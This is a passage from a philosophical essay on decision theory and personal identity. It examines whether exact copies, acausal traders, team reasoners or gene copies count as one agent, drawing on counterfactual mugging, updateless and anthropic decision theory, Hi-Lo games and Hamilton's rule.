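A third participant objected that no law of physics makes anyone care about a pattern more than one particular instance of it. It may be good practice to ignore undetectable differences when deciding what to believe, but that doesn't show that one should ignore them when deciding what to want. Another participant thought that people protect their bodies only because they believe their consciousness depends on them. He compared the reluctant reader to a man who defines himself as his body plus his house and is afraid that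 he would cease to exist if he went outdoors. The objector asked how he could know that people care about their bodies only for that reason. This seems the right question, since plenty of people would rather own an original painting than a perfect copy, even though they know the two look the same.

The participants agreed about everything an outsider could observe. Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, imagines a dying patient who has paid to be scanned and run as a computer simulation. The patient asks his doctor whether he will really wake up there. The doctor replies that there will be a simulation and that there is nothing else to know. Müller grants that no outsider could test the matter, because the simulated patient would say "yes, I woke up" in either case. But he thinks the doctor's answer leaves the patient without guidance, and he looks for laws about what an observer should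 expect to experience next. Before the scan, Ruth might use such a law to work out what to expect, but the woman in room A couldn't use it to decide whether to spend her money on the woman in room B.

### One program and two wallets

The two women can run the same algorithm and still want different things, according to a short argument in Skalse's (2018) *Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility functions*. He says that an agent optimizes a utility function by pushing the world towards states with higher utility. Suppose two copies of a program are in the same environment, and the program's goal is to gain resources. Each copy pulls the resources towards itself, so the copies push the world towards different states and, by this definition, have different utility functions.

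Robert Miles, commenting on the post, traced the difference to words such as "me". A line of code that tells a program to maximize the resources "I" control doesn't rank the states of the world until the program is running somewhere. Another commenter described two clones, Alice and Bob, who fight over dollars because each wants them in a different wallet. Copies of a program that learns by maximizing its own reward signal will also have conflicting goals, even if the code contains no word for the agent, because each copy has its own signal.

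In FDT, the shared algorithm determines what happens in both rooms, but the agent's utility function determines which room's outcomes count. This distinction was easy to miss in the twins' dilemma because the payoffs were symmetrical and whatever was best for one twin was best for the other.

### The two rooms

We can separate the two women's interests by giving a button only to the woman in room A. If she presses it, she loses 1 unit of utility and the woman in room B gains 3. The women will never meet.

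When they wake, neither has seen the number on her door, so each thinks she is equally likely to be in either room. Each considers the policy of pressing the button if she turns out to be in room A:

(−1 + 3)/2 = 1

The policy of not pressing is worth 0, so both women favour pressing. Each would give up any amount less than 1 unit to have a machine press the button automatically. Then one of them looks at her door and sees an A. Pressing is now worth −1 to her, and not pressing is still worth 0. If she is selfish, in the sense that she cares only about what happens to the woman in this room from now on, she refuses to press.

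She isn't making a mistake about how the choices are connected. In the twins' dilemma, an evidentialist cooperated because her own cooperation was a sign that she would receive something. Here the other woman has nothing to send, so pressing is not a sign that the woman in room A will gain anything, however closely the two resemble each other. If each room had a button, this would be the game Ruth played with Omar, in which both gain 2 if both give. A selfish evidentialist would then press hers.

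The change comes entirely from what she has learned. If her probability of being in room A is *p*, the policy is worth −*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 4*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 3/4. Seeing the door raises *p* from 1/2 to 1.

An *updateless* agent still follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its own situation, so an updateless woman in room A presses the button. She knows which room she is in and uses this knowledge to work out which action the policy requires, but not to reconsider the policy.

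A comment on Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* uses a similar example to show why a selfish agent might want to become a different kind of agent. One of two future copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 for the other copy. Before the copying, an egoist hopes that this copy will give the other the 2 units, but if the copy is also an egoist, it will take the 1. So an egoist who expects to be copied has a selfish reason to stop being an egoist beforehand. This argument is persuasive to someone who hasn't yet seen her door, but the woman who has already seen the A can accept all of it and still object that changing now is too late to benefit her.

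### Counterfactual mugging

The woman in room B exists, but Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, a 2009 LessWrong post, describes a case with no such second person. A predictor called Omega, whom Ruth knows to be honest and accurate, tells her that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would hand over $100 after tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100. Ruth had never heard of this arrangement, and she will never meet Omega again.

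Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth −100 × 0.5 + 10,000 × 0.5 = 4,950 dollars, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Now that the coin has landed tails, paying gets her nothing. It could only benefit a Ruth who saw heads, and she doesn't exist. Nesov also rules out her existing in another quantum branch by stipulating that the coin lands the same way in nearly all of them.

According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, an agent who follows CDT or EDT refuses to pay, and an updateless agent pays. CDT gives Ruth no reason to pay because paying has no good effects. EDT gives her no reason either, because she already knows that the coin landed tails, so paying wouldn't be good news. An updateless agent pays because her policy affects what she gets after heads as well as what she loses after tails.

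Nesov's readers offered several ways to make paying seem natural. In one, Ruth imagines Omega telling her instead that the coin landed heads, and that she would have received $10,000 if Omega's simulation of her had paid after tails. She would then wish she were the sort of person who pays, and the only way to be that sort of person is to pay when the time comes.

Another reader described a lottery with a $10,000 prize and only two tickets left, at $100 each. The seller comes to Ruth's street while she is out, and her neighbour Bob buys one for her. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100. Most people who replied thought she should pay him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But repayment is attractive partly for reasons that Nesov deliberately left out of his problem, since Bob is a friend and Ruth may want favours from him in future. It is also unclear whether Bob would have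 kept a winning ticket from someone who wouldn't have repaid him, whereas Omega would withhold the prize from anyone who wouldn't have paid.

A sceptical reader invented "No-mega", an equally honest predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who *would* have refused Omega. Let *p* be the probability, before Ruth meets anyone, that she will meet No-mega rather than Omega. A policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − *p*) dollars and one of refusing is worth 10,000*p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. No-mega still matters to an updateless agent who is face to face with Omega, because she goes by the probabilities she had beforehand, and No-mega would have based its reward on what she would do in this meeting. To know whether to pay, Ruth therefore needs an opinion about all the predictors she might have met instead. Nobody has a good way to form one, although most people would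 presumably think that neither kind of predictor is worth planning for.

Refusing looks much worse in a symmetrical version of the problem. Omega asks Ruth for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives her $10,000 if she would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who pays in both cases is certain to gain $9,900, while someone who refuses in both gets nothing. This amounts to a twins' dilemma between two possible Ruths, each of whom can help the other. Nesov's original problem is like the two rooms, because only one of the Ruths can help the other, and she is the one who has to decide. An argument for paying in the symmetrical version doesn't automatically apply to Nesov's, because in the symmetrical version the Ruth who pays is better off herself.

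Nesov's problem should trouble anyone who holds that an agent includes whatever her policy benefits, because the beneficiary does not exist, rather than being merely distant or hidden. It is easier to say that Ruth pays because of what she would have wanted before the toss than to say that a nonexistent woman who would have seen heads is part of her.

### Adopting the copies' interests

One of Skalse's commenters thought that very intelligent copies would never quarrel over resources. Before observing anything, such an agent would rewrite itself to maximize a weighted sum of all its copies' selfish utilities, with each weight equal to its probability of being that copy. In the two-room example, both weights are 1/2. The woman in room A then counts her own loss as −0.5 and the other woman's gain as 1.5, and presses the button because she now wants the other woman to have the 3 units. She no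 longer needs to be updateless, since seeing the A on her door doesn't change what she wants.

Skalse replied that agents with different preferences always have a reason to merge them if enforcing cooperation would take fewer resources than conflict, so an argument that copies can't really have different utility functions would apply equally to any two very intelligent agents. The commenter answered that merging is much easier for copies. Copies reason identically until they observe something different, so merging involves hardly any trade, whereas nobody can yet formalize acausal trade between agents with different code.

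That is a real advantage, but Skalse's reply still seems right about what the agent has done. The agent changed what it wanted because it expected the new wants to serve the old ones better. It didn't discover that the other copy's good had been its own all along. An agent that expected to share a small boat with a stranger might likewise make itself care about the stranger, and nobody would infer that they had been one person.

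The timing also limits who could do this. Another commenter pointed out that an agent may have to observe its surroundings before it can alter itself, or may not know that it has copies. Two human psychopaths who wished to care about each other equally could hardly do so without rebuilding their brains. An agent that waits until it has seen its door will no longer want to alter itself. Timing also mattered for Finnveden's self-modifying agents, since whom the successor helped depended on when the parent made the change.

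Wei Dai describes a kind of agent that starts out caring about everyone, but each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing. Before looking at their doors, the two women would care about each other. The first would stop caring about the second once she saw an A. An agent that foresaw this would protect its present values by freezing them, and the effect would depend on when it did so. If both women froze their values before looking, they would go on caring about each other, whereas a woman who waited until afterwards would stay selfish.

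A human being might instead decide that the narrowing was a mistake and try to undo it, but it is hard to know how far back to go. If Ruth took her values back to before her first observation, she wouldn't be selfish at all. Wei Dai concludes only that selfishness may raise as many philosophical problems as altruism does.

### Anthropic decision theory

The examples so far have all had two copies. When the number of copies is uncertain, what they should pay for a bet depends on how they feel about each other. Armstrong (2011) works this out for the Sleeping Beauty problem in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. In one version, a fair coin determines how many identical women will exist. There is one woman if it lands heads and two, in separate but identical rooms, if it lands tails. Each woman can buy a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

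Philosophers disagree about whether a woman who wakes in such a room should give tails a probability of 1/2 or 2/3. Armstrong leaves the question open and asks which policy serves her preferences, using only the probabilities an outsider would give. We can call the two possible women Ruth and Vera. If each is equally likely to be the one who exists after heads, Ruth's utilities are as follows.

| | Probability | Total altruist | Average altruist | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
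|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Ruth exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Vera exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest price worth paying | | £2/3 | £1/2 | £2/3 | £1/2 |

A total altruist adds up what everyone gets, so the winnings after tails count twice. An average altruist divides that total by the number of women, so the winnings count once. A physically selfish Ruth cares only about the particular woman called Ruth, so Vera's loss doesn't matter to her when only Vera exists. A psychologically selfish Ruth cares about whichever woman exists after heads, because that woman is psychologically just like her, but after tails she cares only about herself. Her utilities are the same as the average altruist's, so she will pay the same price. A physically selfish Ruth has half the total altruist's expected utility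 at every price, so the two also agree about when to buy.

The average altruist's limit depends on how many other people she cares about. If there is one outsider who exists in either case and gains nothing from the coupon, her limit rises from £1/2 to about £0.57. With ten outsiders it is about £0.65, and it approaches £2/3 as the number grows. Armstrong compares this with a well-known difficulty for people who give tails a probability of 1/2, whose answers depend on whom they count as the relevant group of observers.

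Armstrong bases these results partly on a principle of consistency, which says that an agent can commit a later self to a decision unless the later self has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. Selfish copies have different preferences even though they would state them in the same words, just as two nationalists who both say "my country, right or wrong" may be on opposite sides of a war. For selfish agents he therefore needs another principle, that agents should decide the same way in two situations if the possible joint decisions and everyone's payoffs are the same in both. He admits that a causalist could reject this, but suggests that selfish agents might accept it as a deal that benefits all of them.

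Anthropic decision theory extends this to agents who are not identical. Armstrong defines a *linking* as any restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach. A linking is *self-confirming* if both agents' believing it leads them to make it true. In the twins' dilemma, if both women believe they will choose alike, both cooperate and the belief is true. If they believe they will choose differently, each expects 5 from defecting and nothing from cooperating, so both defect and the belief is false. An agent who follows the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any other agent who would do the same, and then maximizes her expected utility given that linking.

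Two agents can follow this theory and still not be linked. Armstrong considers philosophers who are betting on whether the universe is small or enormous. The small universe contains one such philosopher, and the enormous one contains a trillion trillion. If they are selfish, each will bet on the enormous universe only at about even odds, because each would collect only one prize there. If they are total altruists, each will accept odds of a trillion trillion to one, because all the others would win too. If some are selfish and some are altruistic, the two groups would bet differently even if everyone believed they would bet alike, so no altruist can count on the selfish philosophers to bet as she does.

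Armstrong assumes without argument that different agents have some agreed method for sharing what they gain. Unlike identical copies, they may disagree about this, so the theory is unfinished in this respect. He presents it as a practical way to secure certain gains and doesn't claim that it is the ideal decision theory.

Given these distinctions, what the woman in room A does depends on her preferences. Even after seeing the door, a total altruist presses the button because the women together gain 2 units, and an average altruist presses it because they gain 1 on average. A selfish woman doesn't care about the other's 3 units, whether her selfishness is physical or psychological, since both women certainly exist. Before looking, she would have liked to commit herself to pressing. But Armstrong's principle of consistency doesn't require her to press once she has seen the A, because she no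 longer shares the other woman's interests. Armstrong raises much the same question with chocolate, and says it isn't obvious that someone would give up one on Monday so that a self who won't remember it can have three on Tuesday.

Armstrong would start from what Ruth cares about and infer a useful notion of identity from that. He thinks philosophers usually reason in the wrong direction, by deciding which future people would be Ruth and then inferring whom she should care about. If he is right, the woman in room A can't find out whether the other woman's $1,000 is good for her by first working out whether they are the same person. He also doubts that selfishness is stable, because agents who can change their definition of "self" will have a motive to do so.

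## When separate parts count as one agent

Exact copies can want different things, so Ruth and Vera don't have a common interest just because they are alike. Ruth and Omar aren't alike at all, but each might give something up for the other under a bargain they had both worked out. Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging and the idea of an adjudicator, thinks such traders can be parts of a single agent.

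### Traders as parts of a whole

Nesov makes this claim in a comment on *Optimization at a Distance* (johnswentworth, 2022), which defines agents by what they steer far away. In physics, two events are space-like separated if no signal could get from either one to the other. Nesov thinks alternative possibilities are separated in a similar way. In counterfactual mugging, Ruth might see heads or tails, and neither event leads to the other. He calls a collection of such alternatives "logical space" and says an agent extends through it, much as a body extends through ordinary space. On this view, an agent consists of many possible behaviours in many possible surroundings, so a description of what it actually does leaves part of it out.

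Nesov accepts something very like the claim that seemed odd earlier, that the Ruth who would have seen heads, and who doesn't exist, is part of the Ruth who saw tails. He adds that mutually exclusive alternatives can still affect the same later event, because a predictor may consider what Ruth would do in each of them before deciding.

The parts of an agent usually resemble each other. We can infer a lot about what Ruth would have done after heads from what she does after tails, just as each cell in a body contains a blueprint for the whole body. Nesov sees no reason why the parts must be alike. Parts with quite different designs could also coordinate, as acausal traders do. He finds it natural to treat such traders as "parts of a whole", since they influence each other's behaviour. If they are integrated enough, he thinks the word "agent" fits the whole collective better than any one party.

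Nesov also concedes that there is "essentially nothing new" in this way of talking. Ruth therefore can't use the collective agent as a reason to trade, because there is a collective to describe only if the bargain is already worthwhile.

He doesn't say how much integration is enough, but mutual influence alone can't be sufficient. Suppose a baker makes an extra loaf on Fridays because he expects Ruth to buy it, and she walks to his shop because she expects to find it. They influence each other and both gain, but few people would call them one agent.

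Economics offers one possible test. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker argues that a system acts like an agent if nobody can pump resources out of it. Suppose one market stall gives two pears for an apple, and another gives an apple for a pear. A visitor who arrives with one apple can leave with two, and can repeat this until the stalls run out. If the stalls agreed on a single rate, the visitor could no longer do this and might as well be trading with one person. The other speaker would call such a system agent-like only "with respect to you". That qualification makes the test useless for Ruth and Omar. No visitor can deal with both of them, so nobody could exploit a difference in their rates, and they would have passed as one agent even before either had thought of the other.

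### "What should we do?"

Some theories in philosophy and economics treat several people as one agent without relying on acausal influence. Gold and Sugden (2007) compare several in *Theories of Team Agency*. In standard game theory, each player asks "What should I do?", whereas in *team reasoning* a player asks "What should we do?" She works out which combination of acts would best serve the team's objective and then does her own part of it.

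The game Hi-Lo shows why the question matters. Ruth and Vera each choose "high" or "low". If both choose high, each gets 2 units, and if both choose low, each gets 1. Otherwise they get nothing. In experiments with neutral labels, the overwhelming majority of people choose high. Yet this choice doesn't follow from standard theory. Ruth should choose high if she expects Vera to choose high, but low if she expects Vera to choose low. Vera is in the same position, and knowing that they are both rational doesn't help either of them decide. A team reasoner compares the two matching pairs, sees that one is better for both players, and chooses high.

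Asking the same question in the Prisoner's Dilemma favours cooperation. Gold and Sugden require three things to be common knowledge in the group: that every member identifies with the group, that every member wants the same objective maximized, and that one combination of acts is uniquely best for that objective. Each member should then do her part in that combination.

Gold and Sugden have a good example against the idea that team reasoners are simply people who care about each other. Suppose each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose also that both players care only about the average of their two payoffs.

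| | Vera cooperates | Vera defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth cooperates | 8 | 5 |
| Ruth defects | 5 | 6 |

The players now have exactly the same aim, but the game has become a version of Hi-Lo. If Ruth expects Vera to defect, she should defect too, because 6 is better than 5. Two people with one aim can therefore get stuck with the worse result. To get from a shared aim to cooperation, they also have to treat the pair, rather than each player, as the agent.

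Michael Bacharach, who developed one of the main theories, didn't think people choose to do this. A situation strikes someone as a problem "for us" or as a problem "for me", much as a well-known drawing looks like a duck or like a rabbit. This would help explain why 40 to 50% of people typically cooperate when experimenters have them play a single anonymous Prisoner's Dilemma for money. Let ω be the probability that any given player sees the game as a problem for us, and suppose that players who don't see it that way defect. If those who do see it that way cooperate, the expected average payoff is

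8ω² + 10ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)²

ω must be above 1/2 for this to be more than the 6 they would get by defecting. With the payoffs from the sealed rooms, they should cooperate however small ω is, because the pair averages 2.5 if only one player cooperates, which is better than the 1 they would get if both defected.

Team reasoning can call for cooperation where acausal trade would not. Suppose Ruth identifies with the pair but knows that Vera doesn't and will defect. On one version of team reasoning, Ruth should cooperate anyway. She gets nothing and Vera gets 5, but the pair is better off than if both defected. An acausal trader would never do this, because cooperating is worthwhile to her only insofar as the other party's cooperation depends on hers.

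Robert Sugden's version of team reasoning is closer to trade. He compares it to a treaty that comes into force once enough countries have ratified it. A person can commit to team reasoning in advance, but she acts on it only when she has reason to believe the others have made the same commitment.

Such a reason is hard for Ruth and Omar to find. Margaret Gilbert's theory of plural subjects relies on open expressions of commitment, and a question like "Would you like to dance?" might start that process. Sugden also allows people to learn from experience, so someone who sees that strangers in her town generally give each other directions can infer that they would help her. Ruth can't invite Omar or watch what people in his galaxy do.

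Gold and Sugden describe an underground organization that is closer to Ruth's situation. Each member knows only a few of the others, but all have taken the same oath, so a member can rely on people she couldn't identify, because she knows what they know if they are members. But somebody read the oath to each member, whereas Ruth and Omar would have to work out its wording separately and arrive at the same text.

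### A power that neither has alone

If several units of agency are possible, someone has to decide which one should act. Hurley (2003) argues in *The limits of individualism are not the limits of rationality* that we can judge acts by their consequences without always treating the individual as the unit of agency. Units can overlap, and it can be rational for a person to act as part of a group. In earlier work, she advised people to survey the units available to them and ask which of them ought to exist.

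Bacharach's theory can't accommodate this advice, since he didn't recognize goals that belong to no agent in particular. His position makes it difficult to choose between units. If Ruth chooses by what is best for herself, she is still reasoning as an individual, but if she chooses by what is best for her and Vera together, she seems to have already adopted the larger unit. Hurley avoided this circularity by supposing that some goals ought to be pursued no matter who pursues them, but people who reject such goals will have no neutral way to choose between units.

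She also tried to explain why evidential reasoning appeals to people in some cases and not in others. Neither player in a Prisoner's Dilemma can bring about mutual cooperation alone, but together they can, through ordinary causes. In 1991 she argued that cooperation is attractive because of this collective causal power, not because each choice is evidence about the other. A woman who craves liquorice can't act jointly with her gene, which would explain why giving up liquorice seems pointless. One-boxing in Newcomb's problem may appeal to people because they naturally but wrongly assume they have a collective power.

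Hurley's account works surprisingly well across great distances. Ruth affects her own galaxy and Vera affects hers, so together they can cause both to be full of living oceans without any acausal influence. But Hurley had in mind outcomes that people have agreed on. Without an agreement, the fact that two people could do something together is a poor reason for either to begin. Ruth and a passer-by could lift a piano together, but she would be unwise to lift one end before he showed any interest in lifting the other. Correlation or prediction would give her a reason to expect his help, but her reason to begin would then depend on those links, whereas Hurley wanted it to come from collective power.

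The philosopher Woodard, who cites Hurley, discusses a related idea that doesn't require a collective cause. There may be a reason to do an act because it is part of a good larger pattern of action, whether or not the act helps cause that pattern. Ruth might then have a reason to seed an ocean because many people in many galaxies are doing so. Her act would be part of something larger, but she could still be a separate agent, just as two people picking up litter on the same beach contribute to one pattern and remain two agents.

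### Genes in many bodies

Biologists' candidate for a scattered agent that doesn't depend on anyone's reasoning is the gene. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins treats a gene as something that exists in many bodies at once, as copies. A gene can spread by making one body help another. An animal that dies to save ten close relatives destroys one copy of the gene but may save several.

Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, gives the condition under which natural selection favours helping:

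relatedness × benefit > cost

Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry the helper's gene than a random member of the population is. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Suppose a bird raises one fewer chick of its own to help its sister raise three more. Half of three is 1.5, which is more than 1, so a gene for this kind of help will tend to spread. If the bird did the same for a cousin, the gene would tend to die out, because one eighth of three is only 0.375.

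These are the same numbers as in Ruth and Omar's game, where each could give up 1 unit to provide the other with 3. Ruth should give if Omar's chance of giving is higher by more than 1/3 when she gives than when she doesn't. This is Hamilton's rule, with the difference between those two chances in place of relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely one bird is to have the gene if the other has it, just as the difference in Omar's chances measures how much more likely he is to give if Ruth gives.

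The two cases differ in who gains. The bird may get nothing back from its sister, and it doesn't benefit if the gene spreads, whereas the ocean is something Ruth herself wants. The bird also helps its nieces and nephews by ordinary causal means, by feeding them worms, and the two sisters' copies of the gene come from a common ancestor. A bird on Earth could do nothing for an identical stretch of DNA that had arisen by chance in another galaxy.

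Dawkins warns against taking the gene's agency literally. About one person in 70 carries a single copy of the gene for albinism without being albino. If the gene were looking after its copies, we might expect albinos to be especially kind to each other, since each can see that the other carries it. Dawkins says they probably aren't. The gene would need a separate effect of making people favour albinos, and there is no reason a gene that removes pigment should have one. The gene is like the pink casing on the two calculators, which is the same on both but doesn't affect the sums. Genetic decision theory, which treats identical twins as one agent, overlooks this too. A feature Ruth shares with a distant creature matters to her choice only if it affects what the creature chooses.

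Even biologists disagree about whether the gene is the relevant unit. The conventional view, as Gardner (2011) notes, is that adaptation occurs at the level of the individual organism. One philosopher complained that Dawkins made the real agent a mysterious entity that rides around inside the animal. Dawkins replied that he had only given "selfish" a technical meaning. In the same technical sense, an oak would be altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than would be best for it and so cast less shade on nearby saplings. The defence is fair, but a gene that is selfish only in this sense is a weak precedent for Nesov's collective, which is supposed to be held together by what its members work out about each other.

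### Four tests for membership

These theories suggest four conditions that might make something part of an agent: it *benefits* the agent, its behaviour *depends* on the agent's reasoning, it *shares the agent's aims*, or it follows a *joint plan* with the agent. We can define a joint plan as one that gives each party something to do for an objective they both accept, and that each carries out because it is the plan.

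The table applies these conditions to several candidates for being part of Ruth, who wants oceans everywhere to be full of life.

| Candidate | Benefits Ruth | Depends on her reasoning | Shares her aims | Follows a joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A distant civilization that loves living oceans | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A twin who wants oceans to be barren | No | Yes | No | No |
| Omar, as her trading partner | Yes | Yes | No | For one bargain |
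| An exact copy who also wants living oceans everywhere | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| An exact copy, if both are selfish | Not necessarily | Yes | No | Not necessarily |

If benefiting Ruth were enough to make something part of her, the distant civilization would be part of her, and so would the rain on her garden. Yet the civilization has never considered anyone like her, and it would go on seeding oceans whatever she did. Someone could use the word "part" this way, but then "these events are part of Ruth" would mean only that she benefits from them, so it couldn't explain why she does.

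Dependence has the opposite fault of including too much. Suppose Vera reasons exactly as Ruth does but wants every ocean to be barren. If Ruth works, she fills one ocean and Vera empties another, so Ruth gains nothing. If Ruth stays at home, so does Vera, and Ruth gets the same result without the effort. Ruth's reasoning determines what Vera does as completely as one of Carlsmith's AI systems determines what appears on its copy's whiteboard. But Ruth is worse off the better Vera is at her work, and the most they can hope for is a truce. Dependence alone would make Vera part of Ruth and Newcomb's predictor part of anyone whose choice it predicts.

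Someone might therefore require both benefit and dependence. This excludes the civilization and the hostile twin and admits Omar, but it also admits the baker, who makes Ruth's Friday loaf because he expects her to pay for it. A supporter of the thesis could say that the baker is part of Ruth to a very small degree. They could also look for a reason why a partner she can never meet should be more a part of her than one she sees every week, but it is hard to think of one.

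Shared aims alone are no better as a test. The civilization has Ruth's aims but isn't coordinating with her, and the players who both cared only about their average payoff could still get stuck at 6. Selfish copies don't even share aims, since each wants the money for herself.

That leaves the joint plan, which seems the best of the four. It excludes the civilization and the hostile twin. It also fits Nesov's view of counterfactuals fairly well, because a plan can include instructions for someone who turns out never to exist, as an updateless agent's policy does in counterfactual mugging.

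A joint plan makes Ruth and Omar parts of a pair, but it doesn't make Omar part of Ruth, any more than playing in a quartet makes the cellist part of the violinist. Gold and Sugden argue that a person can't reason about means and ends as an individual and as part of a larger unit at the same time. As an individual, Ruth regards Omar's ocean as what she gets in return for her tower. As a member of the pair, she regards the tower and the ocean as two things the pair has made, with neither given in exchange for the other. Someone who calls Omar Ruth's benefactor because he is part of her is mixing the individual's view with the pair's.

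The two descriptions can also lead to different acts. Suppose that Omar's ocean freezes solid, so that he can no longer do anything for Ruth, and that both of them could have predicted this. As a trader, Ruth has no reason to build the tower. But a single agent that cared equally about towers and oceans, and measured both on the same scale, would still build it, because it would lose 1 unit and gain 3. This difference suggests a reasonable way to give "enough integration" a definite meaning. Parties who help each other only when each can expect to gain are still trading, however elaborate the bargain. They become more like one agent when one of them will accept a loss to increase the total.

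Most of the cooperation that theorists of acausal trade describe would not make the participants one agent by this standard. Treutlein's preferred compromise, for example, guarantees every player some gain, so each has its own reason to cooperate. Agents who had rewritten themselves to maximize a common sum would meet the standard, but they would then be cooperating because of their new goals.

### Planning without contact

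Accurate mutual prediction can be mistaken for a joint plan. In the game Hawk–Dove, two people want the same valuable thing, and each can demand all of it or offer to share. If both offer to share, each gets 2 units. If only one demands everything, that person gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If both demand everything, they fight and each loses 5. Suppose the players, Ruth and Omar, both know that whoever is in Ruth's position always demands everything and whoever is in Omar's always gives way. Each predicts the other correctly, and neither could do better by changing their choice alone.

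Gold and Sugden point out that on one well-known analysis of collective intention, Ruth and Omar seem to intend this outcome *together*. That is hard to believe, since Omar is just avoiding a fight. An acausal threat would have the same structure if it worked. The extortionist and the victim would influence each other's behaviour, which was Nesov's reason for treating traders as parts of a whole. To avoid counting an extortionist and a victim as one agent, he would need to add that the parties must accept a common objective.

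Distance also limits how closely separate parties can work together. Michael Bratman's account of shared activity is about people who keep adjusting to each other, like two singers in a duet. He explicitly excludes cooperation that is arranged entirely in advance, such as a choice of strategies in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Ruth and Omar can only cooperate in that way, because each has to guess what the other will do. If Omar's ocean turns out to be full of acid, Ruth won't hear about it and can't change her plans. They could try to prepare instructions for every accident either of them might have, but each would have to think of the same accidents.

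Exact copies don't need to adjust to each other as long as they see the same things. But, like the players in Hofstadter's telegram puzzle, they can't divide jobs without randomizing. If the best plan requires one woman to seed oceans and the other to guard them, each could toss a coin, but half the time they would end up with the same job. Putting a different number on each woman's door would solve the problem, but it would also be the first difference between them.

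### Identifying with others

One critic on LessWrong, objecting to a writer who counted everyone sufficiently like himself as a larger "meta-me", said that people don't need a new decision theory to identify with a group and aren't secretly using one when they do. This seems clearly right. Football supporters say "we won" about matches they watched on television, and nobody supposes that what they did while watching was correlated with the result. Bacharach's account of how people come to think in terms of "we" doesn't mention correlated choices either.

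The critic also asked where such identification would stop. His picture of the hydrogen atom partly matched the physicist Richard Feynman's, but he didn't conclude that his decisions were Feynman's. He was harsher about acausal trade, which he compared to a man in one asylum who believes he is Napoleon and a woman in another who believes she is Josephine. Their beliefs are mad even though they fit together perfectly. He argued that a trader has to imagine one very specific partner out of countless possible ones, and that anyone who considered all the possible partners would merely be acting under uncertainty.

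This last argument is weaker. Ruth can act under uncertainty and trade at the same time if enough of her possible partners would respond to what she does. Whether enough of them would is a serious question, and asking it isn't a sign of madness. The writer who believed in the meta-me replied that it might be only a useful mental construct, and that the same was true of "life" and "particles". He wasn't relying entirely on his distant counterparts to carry on for him, since he had also signed up for cryonic preservation.

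Ordinary speech already extends the self beyond the body, but the reasons for doing so mostly don't apply to distant partners. Fost (2013), in *The Extended Self, Functional Constancy, and Personal Identity*, starts from remarks such as "I'm parked out back". He thinks "I" refers to the speaker together with her car, because the two are coupled. She controls the car's movements precisely, what happens to the car affects her, and together they can do things that neither could do alone. A notebook can be part of a forgetful man's self for similar reasons. Omar doesn't meet the condition about control. An exact copy of Ruth might seem to meet it, at least in Carlsmith's sense, but what happens to the copy doesn't affect Ruth in the way that damage to the car affects its driver, since she would never know if somebody harmed it.

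Fost also agrees with Parfit that many puzzles about identity call for a decision rather than a discovery, such as whether a stereo is still the same one after its owner has replaced half the components. Some of the disagreement about collective agents may be of this kind. But no one can decide whether Omar would leave his ocean barren if Ruth left her tower unbuilt, and the answer matters much more to Ruth than whether she calls the two of them one agent.

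The boundary of an agent is also distinct from the boundary of a person. *Footnote on Agent-boundaries vs Personal-Identity*, a short essay, maintains that these are separate questions, although progress on one may help with the other. Its author expects the study of agents to help more with questions about persons than the reverse, because people can study the boundaries of agents by looking at the world, whereas nobody knows how science should deal with subjective experience. For example, Ruth and Omar might adopt a single objective and bear losses for each other's sake, but Omar would still have no memory of Ruth's childhood. Conversely, two selfish copies of Ruth would both remember her childhood in detail, even while fighting over the key to her house.
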